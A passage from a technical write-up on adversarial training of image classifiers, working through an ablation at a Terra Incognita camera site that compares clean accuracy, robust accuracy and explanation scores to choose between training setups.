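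On WRN-34-10, the adaptive method beat AWP by at most about half a point under AutoAttack, and in a timing test on the smaller network it took 1.45 times as long per epoch. It is therefore reasonable to start with constant weights and try adaptive ones if no constant setting in the sweep meets the requirements. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) still describes the trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness as hard to handle, despite many such remedies.

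### A worked choice at Location 100

The EGAT ablation is a small example of the final choice. Location 100 is one of the wildlife-camera sites in Terra Incognita. All figures are percentages, and lower is better only for sufficiency.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 92.34 | 12.13 | 54.50 | 26.32 |
| Alignment only | 93.88 | 26.64 | 55.18 | 18.67 |
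| Adversarial only | 91.16 | 62.40 | 59.66 | 43.17 |
| Both | 91.24 | 55.27 | 86.47 | 51.28 |

"Alignment only" beats "neither" on every measure, so the developer can discard "neither". Each of the remaining three options is best on at least one measure, so the choice depends on the developer's requirements.

| Requirement | Choose the best | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy of at least 93% | Comprehensiveness | Alignment only |
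| Robust accuracy of at least 60% | Comprehensiveness | Adversarial only |
| Clean at least 90%, robust at least 50% | Comprehensiveness | Both |
| Clean at least 90%, robust at least 50% | Sufficiency | Adversarial only |
| Clean at least 90%, robust at least 25% | Sufficiency | Alignment only |

The third and fourth rows have the same minimums but different winners. Many developers would give up seven points of robust accuracy for such a large gain in comprehensiveness, but adding alignment also made sufficiency worse. If sufficiency were the only explanation score, "both" would stay on the Pareto front only because its clean accuracy is 0.08 points higher than that of "adversarial only", a difference of about one test image.

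Subtracting sufficiency from comprehensiveness helps to reconcile the two scores. The network's confidence in the whole image cancels out, leaving its confidence when it sees only the highlighted region minus its confidence when it sees everything else. The difference is 28.2 points for "neither", 36.5 for "alignment only", 16.5 for "adversarial only" and 35.2 for "both". Alignment more than doubled this difference for the adversarially trained network, but only brought it to about the level that alignment achieved without adversarial training.

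Whether to choose "both" also depends on how strict the developer's minimum for robust accuracy is. The 55.27% robust accuracy of "both" was measured with ten-step PGD, and the four Terra Incognita test sets average about 550 images, which would give a standard error of about two points. A stronger attack could easily bring the figure below 50%. A developer who needs at least 50% should repeat the evaluation with AutoAttack before choosing "both" over "adversarial only", which scores seven points higher.
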